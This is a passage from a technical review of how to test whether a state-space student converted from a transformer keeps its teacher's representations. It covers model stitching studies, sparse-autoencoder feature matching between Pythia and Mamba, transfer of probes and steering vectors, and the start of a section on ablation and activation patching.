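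Direct matching and task-loss matching can give different results, as the four-token teacher from earlier sections shows. Suppose the teacher is the receiver, with states $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, and its later layers output "yes" when the two coordinates add up to more than zero. The right answers are then yes, no, yes, no. Suppose also that the sender has kept only the answer, so its states are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Direct matching sends 1 to $(0.5,1)$ and −1 to $(-0.5,-1)$. All four answers are right, but the fit leaves half of the receiver's squared norm unexplained, so we can tell that the sender has lost a feature. Task-loss matching might send 1 to $(100,0)$ and −1 to $(-100,0)$. The answers are again right, and more confident, but we can't detect the missing feature from the score, and the receiver never produces such states itself.

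The map is usually affine, meaning a matrix plus a constant vector. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe this as a compromise. Without any map, even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would not fit together. If all of the receiver's later layers were retrained, the test could not reliably distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one. A complicated map could likewise learn the task itself. To check that an affine map does not, Bansal and colleagues also stitched an untrained sender onto a trained receiver, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. Insulla and colleagues suggest the same control for measuring unwanted learning.

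How well a stitching map works depends on more than its number of trainable parameters. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that affine maps nearly recovered the original accuracy of a small image network. Maps of reduced rank did much worse, even though they had more free parameters than maps that only reorder and rescale coordinates.

In a transformer, the same affine map acts on each token separately, so it cannot move information between tokens as a sequence mixer does.

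### When no map is needed

A squared L2 penalty without a projection has the same form as direct matching, except that $T$ is fixed at the identity and training changes the sender, which here is the student. With a learned linear projection, the penalty trains both $T$ and the student. Either way, the student is trained to be easy to stitch onto its teacher, so a good direct-matching score on the training texts shows only that the training worked.

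In the limiting case, one aligned student block replaces the teacher's block $l$, with no map before or after it. The teacher's first $l-1$ blocks produce $h_{l-1}$, the student's block turns this into $\hat f_l(h_{l-1})$, and the teacher's remaining blocks process the result. If the student's block reproduces $h_l$ exactly, the output is exactly the teacher's. Otherwise, the change in output shows how much the block's error matters, which cannot be determined from the distance between $\hat f_l(h_{l-1})$ and $h_l$.

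Such a swap fails between networks trained separately. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) connected two image networks without a map, and the error rate was above 99%. A swap that works therefore shows that the student's block uses the teacher's coordinates for both its input and its output. This is expected when the student inherits the teacher's other weights, but it is worth checking.

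The result of swapping a block should be compared with the result of removing it, because each block only adds to the residual stream and a transformer may lose little without one. The assembled student should also be tested, since good results from separate swaps don't guarantee that it works, as Phi-Mamba's low LAMBADA score after MOHAWK's hidden-state stage showed.

A stricter version runs the student's first $l$ blocks followed by the teacher's remaining ones, again without a map. Increasing $l$ one block at a time would show where the accumulated error starts to damage the output.

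### What successful stitches seemed to show

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers to find out whether differences between trained networks are real or only apparent. They trained these layers on the task loss and used AlexNet, an early convolutional image network, as the receiver. One sender was trained to classify objects from ImageNet, as AlexNet was, another to classify scenes from the Places dataset, and a third on both datasets. The table gives the percentage error rate on ImageNet for stitches after each of the five convolutional layers. AlexNet alone had an error rate of 43%.

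| Sender's training data | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 50 |
| ImageNet and Places | 43 | 46 | 47 | 49 | 52 |
| Places | 43 | 47 | 50 | 54 | 65 |

They concluded that early layers hold generic descriptions of an image and that later layers become specific to the task. In a related experiment, they fitted maps that compensate for turning an image upside down. From the third layer on, maps fitted by task loss gave better classification than maps fitted to the features, even though the latter reconstructed the features more accurately, so low reconstruction error was already an imperfect guide to performance.

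Two studies in 2021 turned stitching into a way to measure similarity. Bansal and colleagues stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and found penalties of at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. The architectures included several convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Networks trained without labels could also be stitched onto one trained with labels, with a penalty of up to 5 points. In one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points.

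Stitching can also show that one sender is better than another, which a symmetric measure such as CKA cannot. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues took their results as support for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. This inference assumes that networks with very different representations would fail to stitch, which they state but did not test on trained networks. An untrained sender did fail, but it had not learned any useful features.

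Csiszárik and colleagues concluded more narrowly that convolutional networks with different starting weights can usually be matched, and that similarity scores poorly predict how well. Task-loss matching nearly recovered the receiver's accuracy in most cases, and even the worst stitch kept 80% of it. Direct matching often worked well but failed badly at several layers.

In their most telling experiment, they started with the direct-matching map and trained it on the task loss. As the stitched network's predictions improved, the CKA between the mapped states and the receiver's own tended to fall. They also stitched a network onto itself and penalised CKA while preserving accuracy, and CKA fell below 0.7 with barely any change in accuracy. The map was therefore producing states that the receiver could use but would not have produced itself, although at this point that seemed more like a problem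 with CKA than with stitching.

### Distant layers also fit

If stitching measures similarity, a layer should fit best onto layers that do a similar job. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tested this with 16 small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, stitching every block of each sender to every block of each receiver. Almost any sender layer fitted onto every receiver layer at the same or a smaller relative depth, however far apart they were. For example, a layer near the end of one network could replace the first few layers of another. The researchers had expected a good match only between layers at similar depths.

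Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may keep most of the information in the image, or at least the class, which is all the stitched network needs to pass on. Alternatively, the map may "hack" the receiver by giving it unrealistic states that happen to produce the right class. To test the second explanation, they trained some maps on the task and others to minimise the distance between the mapped states and the receiver's own, then compared those distances. The task-trained maps usually produced states further from the receiver's own, as expected, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

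Balogh and Jelasity made the test harder to dispute by stitching layers within a single network, because a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer, whatever "similar" means. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks with eight blocks each and ten small vision transformers with twelve blocks each, all on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right layer scored as most similar under each measure. Between two networks, the right layer is the one at the same position. Direct matching appears twice because it can be scored by either the stitched network's accuracy or the remaining distance between states.

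| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.17 | 18.33 |
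| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.50 | 8.33 |
| *Guessing* | *12.5* | *8.3* | *12.5* | *8.3* |

Task-loss matching failed to identify the same layer in more than a third of the ResNet cases and three quarters of the transformer cases. Each fit started from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity map for identical layers, so training moved away from the correct answer. Some of these failures are probably near-ties, since small differences decide which layer comes first if many reach almost the receiver's full accuracy. But a measure that gives nearly every pair of layers a high score does little to distinguish them.

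The results between two transformers are harder to interpret, since every measure did poorly. Block 5 of one transformer may not do the same job as block 5 of another with a different random start, in which case the test has no right answer. A converted student inherits most of its weights block by block, so the same test would be fairer with such a student.

### Do stitched states look like real ones?

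Balogh and Jelasity also tested the hacking explanation directly, by checking whether mapped states fall outside the range of states that the receiver normally produces. For each layer, they trained a separate detector network to classify images from the receiver's states at that layer. They then trained it further to give these states a different energy score from states produced by a large set of unrelated images. The energy of a state $h$ is

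$$E(h)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k(h)},$$

where $z_k$ is the detector's score for class $k$. A familiar state normally gives at least one class a high score and so has low energy.

They then compared the energies of mapped and genuine states. Their summary statistic is 0.5 if the detector cannot tell the two apart and 1 if it separates them completely. With task-loss matching, it was close to 1 for most pairs of layers, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. The exceptions were mainly early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Some layers stitched to themselves also produced unusual states, even though training started from the correct map. With direct matching, only stitches with low accuracy produced unusual states.

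The detector could be responding to a shift that the receiver's later layers ignore, so an unusual state isn't necessarily a problem. But together with the layer-identification results, the test is strong evidence that high accuracy under task-loss matching often comes from states unlike the receiver's own. Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a measure of similarity. They also repeated the sensitivity and specificity tests of Ding and colleagues on three image datasets and two architectures. Direct matching, scored by accuracy, always had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with differences in probe accuracy. The lowest correlations were 0.63 for CKA and 0.42 for PWCCA.

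Task-loss matching can make almost any two layers fit together, so when it fails, that is still useful evidence that the layers really are different.

### Colour, noise and birdsong

In the experiments above, sender and receiver had learned the same task from similar images, so their hidden states might have been alike. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched networks that they had trained to use different information. One network learned to name a handwritten digit on a background of random colour, and another learned to name the background colour while the digit varied at random. The researchers then fitted the stitch on images in which each digit always had its own background colour, so either cue gave the answer. At every layer they tried, they could stitch the colour network's early layers onto the digit network's later layers, and the combination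 was more accurate than the digit network alone.

The colour network might still have passed on the digit's shape without using it. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by giving the sender plain patches of colour instead of digits and stitching it onto a network trained on grey digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, while the receiver had scored 99.0% on its own digits. They then replaced the sender's states with ten random vectors, one per class, plus noise, and this also worked. With a receiver trained on ImageNet, similar noise failed at the first two stitching points but reached 97% accuracy at the third and 100% after that.

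Stitching also worked between an image network and one trained on recordings of birdsong. At the last layer, the combination classified ten kinds of image with 88% accuracy, higher than the birdsong network's 78% on birds. Another test stitched a digit network onto itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 should produce the answer 8. The map learned the shift, most easily in later layers.

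Their explanation is that the sender's states form a separate cluster for each class. This is geometrically plausible because, if the centres of $k$ clusters span $k-1$ dimensions, an affine map can send them to any $k$ points. Ten classes need only nine dimensions, and hidden states have hundreds. The map can then move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer, whatever the clusters originally represented. Consistent with this, stitched accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added more noise, which blurred the clusters together.

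A defender of stitching could object that most of these examples depart from the usual procedure, because they fit the map on a task that the receiver never learned. Smith and colleagues did this deliberately, to exclude leaked information. Their first experiment addresses part of the objection, because both networks could solve the task used for the stitch. Even there, a successful stitch didn't show that the two networks used the same cue.

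### Matching the receiver's later layers

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, looked for an objective between the two extremes. Task-loss matching is too forgiving, because any state that leads to the right answer is good enough. Direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. Their alternative, functional latent alignment, compares the stitched network with the receiver at the joint and at every later layer up to the one before the output:

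$$\min_T\ \mathbb E_x\sum_{l=j}^{k-1}c_l\,\frac{\|B_{j+1:l}(T(A_{\le i}(x)))-B_{\le l}(x)\|}{\|B_{\le l}(x)\|}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of layers in the receiver, $B_{j+1:l}$ is its layers from $j+1$ to $l$, and the weights $c_l$ add up to 1. The term for $l=j$ is direct matching, with each error divided by the length of the receiver's state. The other terms measure how the error changes as it passes through the receiver. A map that gets the right answer through unusual intermediate states would score badly.

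This did not solve the problem. In one test, the sender had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel that revealed the class, and it did barely better than chance on images without the pixel. The receiver had learned from ordinary images. All the objectives tested, including direct matching and functional latent alignment, still gave high similarity in the deeper layers. In another test, neither network had ever seen such pixels, but they were added to the images used to fit the stitch. Every objective produced a stitch that made some use of them. If direct matching can fail in this way, the tests by Balogh and Jelasity do not establish it as a safe measure of whether two networks use the same information.

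A low error on ordinary inputs can't show what a network ignores, so the researchers changed the inputs. For each training image, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the sender's state at the joint was almost the same as for the image, although the input still looked like noise. They fitted the map on these artificial inputs, using the receiver's response to them as the target, and tested it on ordinary images. If the receiver ignores the same differences as the sender, it responds to each artificial input much as it does to the matching image, and the map works. Otherwise the map learns the wrong targets and fails.

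With this change, agreement between the pixel-trained sender and the ordinary receiver quickly fell to chance in deeper layers. As one would expect, similarity was also highest when a network was stitched to itself, lower with a network that had a different random start, and lowest with one trained by a different method. The method needs the receiver's response as a target, so it does not help when the map learns from correct labels alone. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true functional similarity to check the result against.

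The idea matters for converted students because a model with a fixed-size memory must eventually map some different long texts to the same recurrent state, even when its teacher can distinguish them. Stitches fitted on ordinary text might never reveal this. But the image method does not transfer directly to text, because tokens are discrete and noise cannot be adjusted gradually into a valid text.

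### What a stitch can establish for a converted student

A failed stitch shows that the map did not produce hidden states the receiver could use, which can happen for several reasons. Csiszárik and colleagues found that task-loss training sometimes stopped at a poor solution, so the best score found is only a lower bound on the best possible score. Starting from the direct-matching map consistently helped. A stitch will also fail if the sender is bad at the task. This may have happened when Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on heavily stylised images onto an ImageNet network and got 49% accuracy at best, against the receiver's 76%. Failure is most informative when the sender performs well and the map has been trained on the task loss from several starting points.

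A successful stitch under task-loss matching shows that some affine function of the sender's states leads the receiver to the right outputs on the test inputs. It doesn't show that the two networks hold the same information or use the same cues. Success under direct matching, with a small remaining distance on new inputs, also shows that the receiver's states can be read linearly from the sender's. Success without a map shows that the two networks share coordinates as well. None of these results shows how the sender computed its states. For example, a student's mixer could reach the right state with mixing weights different from the teacher's, and the stitch would work equally well.

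*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) describes a further problem with stitching in one direction. A successful map can use parts of the sender's state that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour, and it needs to produce only a few kinds of state that the receiver can use. A converted student's residual stream may well contain information that its own later blocks ignore, and a stitch onto the teacher would count that information in the student's favour. Also stitching the teacher's early blocks onto the student's later ones would help detect this.

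Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Bansal and colleagues left language to future work, and Csiszárik and colleagues used only convolutional networks. Grant compared recurrent networks and two-layer transformers trained on counting tasks. Grant also compared fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, but those versions share one architecture. None of these studies stitched a trained transformer to a state space model converted from it.

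Language models could make stitching either more or less reliable. A classifier with ten classes needs only ten usable states, whereas a language model has to give different predictions for far more contexts than its hidden state has coordinates. An affine map cannot send each of those contexts to an arbitrary state, so the trick that worked with random noise should be much harder. Later attention layers also read the mapped states of earlier tokens, which further constrains the map. But those layers can also compensate for the student's errors. If the student's early blocks fail to retrieve a name from earlier in the text, the teacher's remaining attention layers may retrieve it, and the stitched network will then succeed where the student fails.

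The most useful stitching test for a converted student would therefore use no map between the networks, or only one fitted by matching hidden states directly. It would compare the stitched network's full next-token probabilities with the teacher's on new texts, including some where the answer depends on a detail from much earlier. It would also need to join the networks late enough that few of the teacher's attention layers remain to correct the student's errors.

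## Comparing individual features across architectures

A stitch shows whether one network can use another's hidden states, but not which features the two share. Someone who has found a feature in the teacher, such as one for French text, will want to know whether the student has it too. Finding out requires a list of each model's features and a way to match features between the lists.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature matching

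A network can represent far more features than its hidden states have coordinates, because only a few features are present at any one token. The usual tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$f_i(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top h+b_i),\qquad \tilde h=\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\,d_i.$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so each activation $f_i(h)$ is either zero or a positive number that measures how strongly the feature is present. The number of features $F$ is much larger than the width of the hidden state. Training minimises

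$$\|h-\tilde h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, raises the loss for every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each state from only a few. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. The features come without labels, so researchers infer what each one represents from the texts that activate it most.

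Two models' feature directions are in different coordinates, but their activations on the same text are directly comparable. For feature $i$ of model $A$, the best match in model $B$ has the correlation

$$\rho_i=\max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f_i^A,\,f_j^B\big),$$

taken over many tokens. The four-token teacher from earlier sections shows how this differs from CKA. Its states are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, and since activations can't be negative, an ideal autoencoder would use four features, each active on one token. Student A, whose states are a rotated copy, has rotated directions but the same pattern of activations, so every feature finds a match with a correlation of 1. Student B has lost the first coordinate, and its autoencoder finds only the last two features. The best correlation for the teacher's first feature is then −0.33, which exposes a loss that barely lowered CKA.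 The method can still overlook weak features, because an autoencoder trained on squared error gains little from learning a feature with a small share of the variance.

### Pythia and Mamba share most of their features

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, applied this method to two small language models that had never been aligned with each other: Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, a state space model. Both were trained on the same dataset with the same tokenizer. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 blocks and each of Mamba's 24. They then recorded activations on a million tokens and searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature.

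A search over more than half a million candidates will find some correlation by chance. To measure this, Pythia's features were also matched with those of an equally sparse random autoencoder. Two further comparisons show how high the score could realistically go.

| Pythia's features compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder on the same model | 0.806 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.725 |
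| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random autoencoder | about 0.2 |

The 2024 preprint of *Towards Universality*, which used different text, gave 0.81, 0.76 and 0.74 for the first three rows. In both versions, changing the architecture lowers the score less than changing the random seed does. The largest drop, about 0.19 from a perfect score of 1, appears even when both autoencoders are trained on the same model.

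More than a quarter of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature with a correlation above 0.95. For over 60% of features, the correlation of the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of that of the best match in the other Pythia model. Individual neurons matched much less well. Their mean correlation was 0.291, against 0.078 by chance, and fewer than 15% exceeded 0.4. This is understandable, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and Mamba has no direct counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons.

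Features for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix, matched best. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how complex each feature was, and the correlation between matched features fell as complexity rose. They point out that two complex features can share a theme but differ in which examples activate them most, so a moderate correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the features represent different concepts. Features with a correlation below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning. A high average correlation may therefore reflect shared vocabulary and grammar more than the abstract concepts that safety researchers usually care about.

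Matched features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers, active on the phrase "more or less", matched one in layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The correspondence was looser in the early layers, where simple features take up a larger share of Mamba's depth. Wang and colleagues found similar results with RWKV, another recurrent language model, and with models of 2.8 billion parameters.

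Models can share features but move information differently. When a text contains token A followed by token B and later repeats A, both transformers and Mamba tend to predict B. In a transformer, one attention head marks B with the token that came before it, and a later head uses that mark to find B. Mamba uses the same general method but moves the information by a different route. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour in Mamba mainly to the recurrent state of layer 17, where a short convolution combines A and B and writes them into memory at the position after B.

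### How reproducible are the features?

Comparing two autoencoders trained on the same model matters because they can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seeds. Each had about 131,000 features, but they shared only 30% of them. TopK autoencoders were less stable across seeds than those with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to break down hidden states rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

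This instability may matter less than the 30% figure implies. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct hidden states and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually, but groups of them covered subspaces that did recur, so two autoencoders may divide the same subspace differently. If a teacher feature has no match in the converted student, that is therefore weak evidence that the student lost it, unless the feature reliably reappears in new autoencoders trained on the teacher.

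### The 99.98% figure

A more recent comparison reports almost complete agreement between the two architectures. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature was active, not how strongly, and measured the overlap between two features with the Jaccard similarity:

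$$J=\frac{\text{tokens on which both are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}}.$$

They found that 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features, or 99.98%, had a Pythia feature with $J>0.35$, and called these features strongly aligned.

The scores don't support that description. A perfect match would score 1, but the matches for the Mamba features scored between 0.234 and 0.411. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each is active on only about half of the tokens that activate the other. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing this range, so the 99.98% figure means that nearly all the scores fall in the upper part of a narrow and fairly low range. By contrast, a quarter of the features in the study by Wang and colleagues had nearly perfect matches.

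A score of 0.35 may be no better than chance, depending on how often the features are active, which the study does not report. Two unrelated features that are each active on a fraction $p$ of tokens have an expected score of about $p/(2-p)$. If they are active on 1% of tokens, this is 0.005, and 0.35 would be far above chance. If they are active on 52%, the expected score is itself 0.35. A single Pythia feature that is active on every token could also produce high scores throughout, because its score with any Mamba feature equals the fraction of tokens on which that Mamba feature is active. If most Mamba features were active on 35% to 41% of tokens, they would all pass the test without any shared meaning. Counting every activation above zero makes such high rates more likely.

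Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their categories only describe the observed data and that they still need a baseline from random pairs. They also note that the Pythia autoencoder had 32,768 features, so each Mamba feature had more possible matches. Their results are compatible with widespread feature sharing, but the evidence for it comes from the earlier study.

The same problems affect their account of the three features below the cut-off. One responded to a mixture of web addresses, timestamps and foreign words, while its closest Pythia feature responded only to timestamps in tables. They hypothesize that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting details, but the mixture could also arise because the Mamba autoencoder is smaller.

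### An unaligned student as the control

Pythia and Mamba share many features without any alignment, so finding the teacher's features in a converted student is not evidence that alignment put them there. For example, if a student's features matched its teacher's with a mean correlation of 0.72, that would be only 0.04 higher than the correlation between Pythia and a separately trained Mamba model. The student may also have inherited features along with the teacher's embeddings and MLPs, and those features would have survived without an alignment penalty.

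To isolate the penalty's effect, one would train two students with the same architecture, copied weights, data, number of tokens and output distillation, and apply the penalty to only one of them. A model trained from scratch would show how much any competent model of that architecture shares with the teacher, and a second autoencoder trained on the teacher would show the highest score to expect. The most informative features would be those that the aligned student shares with the teacher and the unaligned student lacks.

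No published study appears to have made this comparison for a converted student. Bick and colleagues trained Phi-Mamba with and without the hidden-state stage, which produced a suitable pair of models, but the two students differed by 7.8 points on benchmarks, so the better one might have more of the teacher's features simply because it is a better language model. A fair test would train the unaligned student for longer, until it predicted text as well as the aligned one.

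Some studies have used related controls. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared distilled students with independently trained ones and found that the distilled students' class boundaries were nearly always more similar to the teacher's. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) added a control with a random teacher signal and included a form of distillation that matches internal feature maps. Both studies measured how similarly the networks behaved but did not compare their individual features.

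*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study at the level of features. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that encodes several models' hidden states on the same token as one shared list of activations. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's state from those activations, using a separate set of directions for each model. Because the models share activations, their features don't need to be paired afterwards. A feature whose direction is long in one model and very short in the others belongs mainly to that model.

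Each crosscoder covered three models at once: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. The student, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, learned from one of three teachers by generating its own answers and matching the teacher's next-token probabilities. Distillation created no new features with any of the three teachers. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mainly their own, and the student's share of these was 0.19 both before and after training. Activation frequency changed by less than 20% for over 98% of the student's frequently used features.

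Yu and colleagues' finished student shared most of its teacher's features, but an earlier checkpoint shows that it had those features before distillation. Without that checkpoint, they might have credited distillation for the overlap. However, this student was already a trained transformer, and distillation from one of the teachers barely changed it. A converted student has much more to learn, since its new sequence mixers may start from random values. The study also used no hidden-state penalty, so it does not show what such a penalty would add.

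Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used them to compare Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek. These models are all transformers, but the method needs only hidden states for the same text, so it could also compare a teacher with both an aligned student and an unaligned one.

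### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

A more practical test is to take a tool built for one model and use it on another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved linear probes and steering vectors between transformers of different sizes. A steering vector changes a model's behaviour when added to its hidden state. They fitted affine maps in both directions by direct matching, with a penalty for failing to undo each other. To check the maps, they stitched the two models together and measured the next-token loss.

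| Models | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Smaller model alone | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

No combination performed better than the smaller model alone, so the maps preserved much of what the models represent but not everything the larger model uses.

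Probes transferred well. A probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia was applied to the larger Pythia's states after they were mapped into the smaller model's space. Over eight datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make Gemma answer in another European language and moved them between the two model sizes. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, usually better for more common ones. Vectors that steer the format of an answer transferred weakly.

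The same maps can transfer a whole autoencoder, but the result was much worse than an autoencoder trained on the receiving model, partly because an autoencoder from a narrower model can cover only some of the wider model's dimensions. Starting further training from the transferred autoencoder still cut the computation needed to reach a good reconstruction by 30% to 50%. Features for sentence structure transferred consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly.

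In each of these pairs, both transformers belonged to the same family. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead uses models from three different families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The Qwen3.5 models combine attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, so transfers to and from Qwen also involve a partial change of sequence mixer, although the study was not designed to test this.

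Probes and steering vectors need different maps. If $M_{A\to B}$ turns states of model $A$ into states of model $B$, a steering vector $\delta$ becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$, because it is a change in the state. A probe $w$ gives the score $w^\top h_A$. Substituting $h_A\approx M_{B\to A}h_B+b$ gives

$$w^\top h_A\approx\big(M_{B\to A}^\top w\big)^\top h_B+w^\top b,$$

so the transferred probe is $M_{B\to A}^\top w$. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text and then moved probes and vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. The probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect, less than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this gap arises because probe scores were close to their maximum, and most individual cases fell between the study's thresholds for strong and weak sharing.

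Even within one model, probing and steering favoured different directions. The best probe for truthfulness, used as a steering vector, had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements, with side effects held equal. Reading a property from a student's hidden states is therefore weaker evidence than changing the student's behaviour by steering along the property's direction.

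Simple maps can be enough to align features between models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a single rotation from one language model's directions to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated directions had 92% of the best linear map's steering effect. The models were transformers from five families that had never been aligned with each other.

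If a fitted map preserves over 80% of a probe's performance between unrelated models, the same result between teacher and student is not evidence that the alignment penalty helped. A harder test for a student trained with an L2 penalty is whether the teacher's probes and steering vectors work on it without any map. This is equivalent to using the identity as the map, which leaves the vector unchanged in both transfer formulas. This test also needs an unaligned student with the same copied weights as a control, since those weights might keep it close enough to the teacher's coordinates to do well too.

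### Features inside the recurrent state

All the features discussed so far come from the residual stream. A recurrent student also has a memory inside each sequence mixer, and a penalty on the block's output constrains that memory only through its effect on the outputs at later tokens. As shown earlier, an invertible change to a Mamba-2 layer's recurrent state can leave every output the same. Two equally well-aligned students could also store different information about a text if training never required them to retrieve it.

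An ordinary autoencoder is a poor fit for the recurrent state in Gated DeltaNet, because each token writes to that state by adding a matrix $\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$, the product of one value vector and one key vector. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder whose features have the same form, $u_iw_i^\top$, so that one feature can stand in for one write. Young tested this on Qwen3.5-0.8B by replacing a single write with the most active feature, letting the model continue, and measuring the KL divergence from the original next-token distribution.

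Substituting the learned feature for the write did less damage than deleting the write at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the feature, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random feature. However, a feature can beat deletion while replacing only a small part of what the write contributed. In layer 1, for example, the median divergence was 2.07 with the feature and 2.82 with deletion. A version adapted to Mamba-2 beat deletion at 88.1% of positions in a 370-million-parameter model.

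Young also reports several failures. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the features beat deletion only 48% of the time, although its autoencoder reconstructed the memory more accurately than the smaller model's did. A formula accurately predicted how an added feature would change token scores in the small Qwen model, but it failed in Mamba-2. An attempt to steer Mamba-2's writing through its memory also failed. More complex features, each made from two matrix products, brought little improvement.

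Reproducibility is a greater obstacle to comparing students. When Young retrained the autoencoder on the same model with a new seed, fewer than 1% of the features closely matched the originals. If an aligned and an unaligned student had different memory features, most of the difference could therefore come from the autoencoders. A transformer teacher also has no recurrent state to compare with, only a cache of separate keys and values. A more reliable test would be to remove or replace the same token's write in both students and compare how their later predictions change.

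## Causal tests of the student's mechanism

A student can hold the teacher's features without using them. To find out what a network uses, researchers change something inside it and measure the effect on the output. Making the same change in teacher and student shows whether corresponding parts do the same job.

### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head, and measures how much worse the network performs. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero, but later layers don't normally receive a zero there and may fail for that reason alone. Researchers therefore often replace the output with its average over many texts, which removes the information specific to the current text.

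Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. Take the earlier sentence about John and Mary, which should end with "Mary", and a corrupted version with other names. Run the network on both, then rerun the corrupted version with one head's output copied from the original. If the answer moves back towards "Mary", that head's output carries information that helps produce the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the network needs that information. The usual score is the logit difference:

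$$\ell_{\text{Mary}}-\ell_{\text{John}}=\log\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}.$$

A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John", and a negative value means the network gives the wrong name the higher probability.

A head can affect the answer directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, through a later head that reads from the stream. Path patching measures the indirect effect separately by replacing the first head's output only where the later head reads it.

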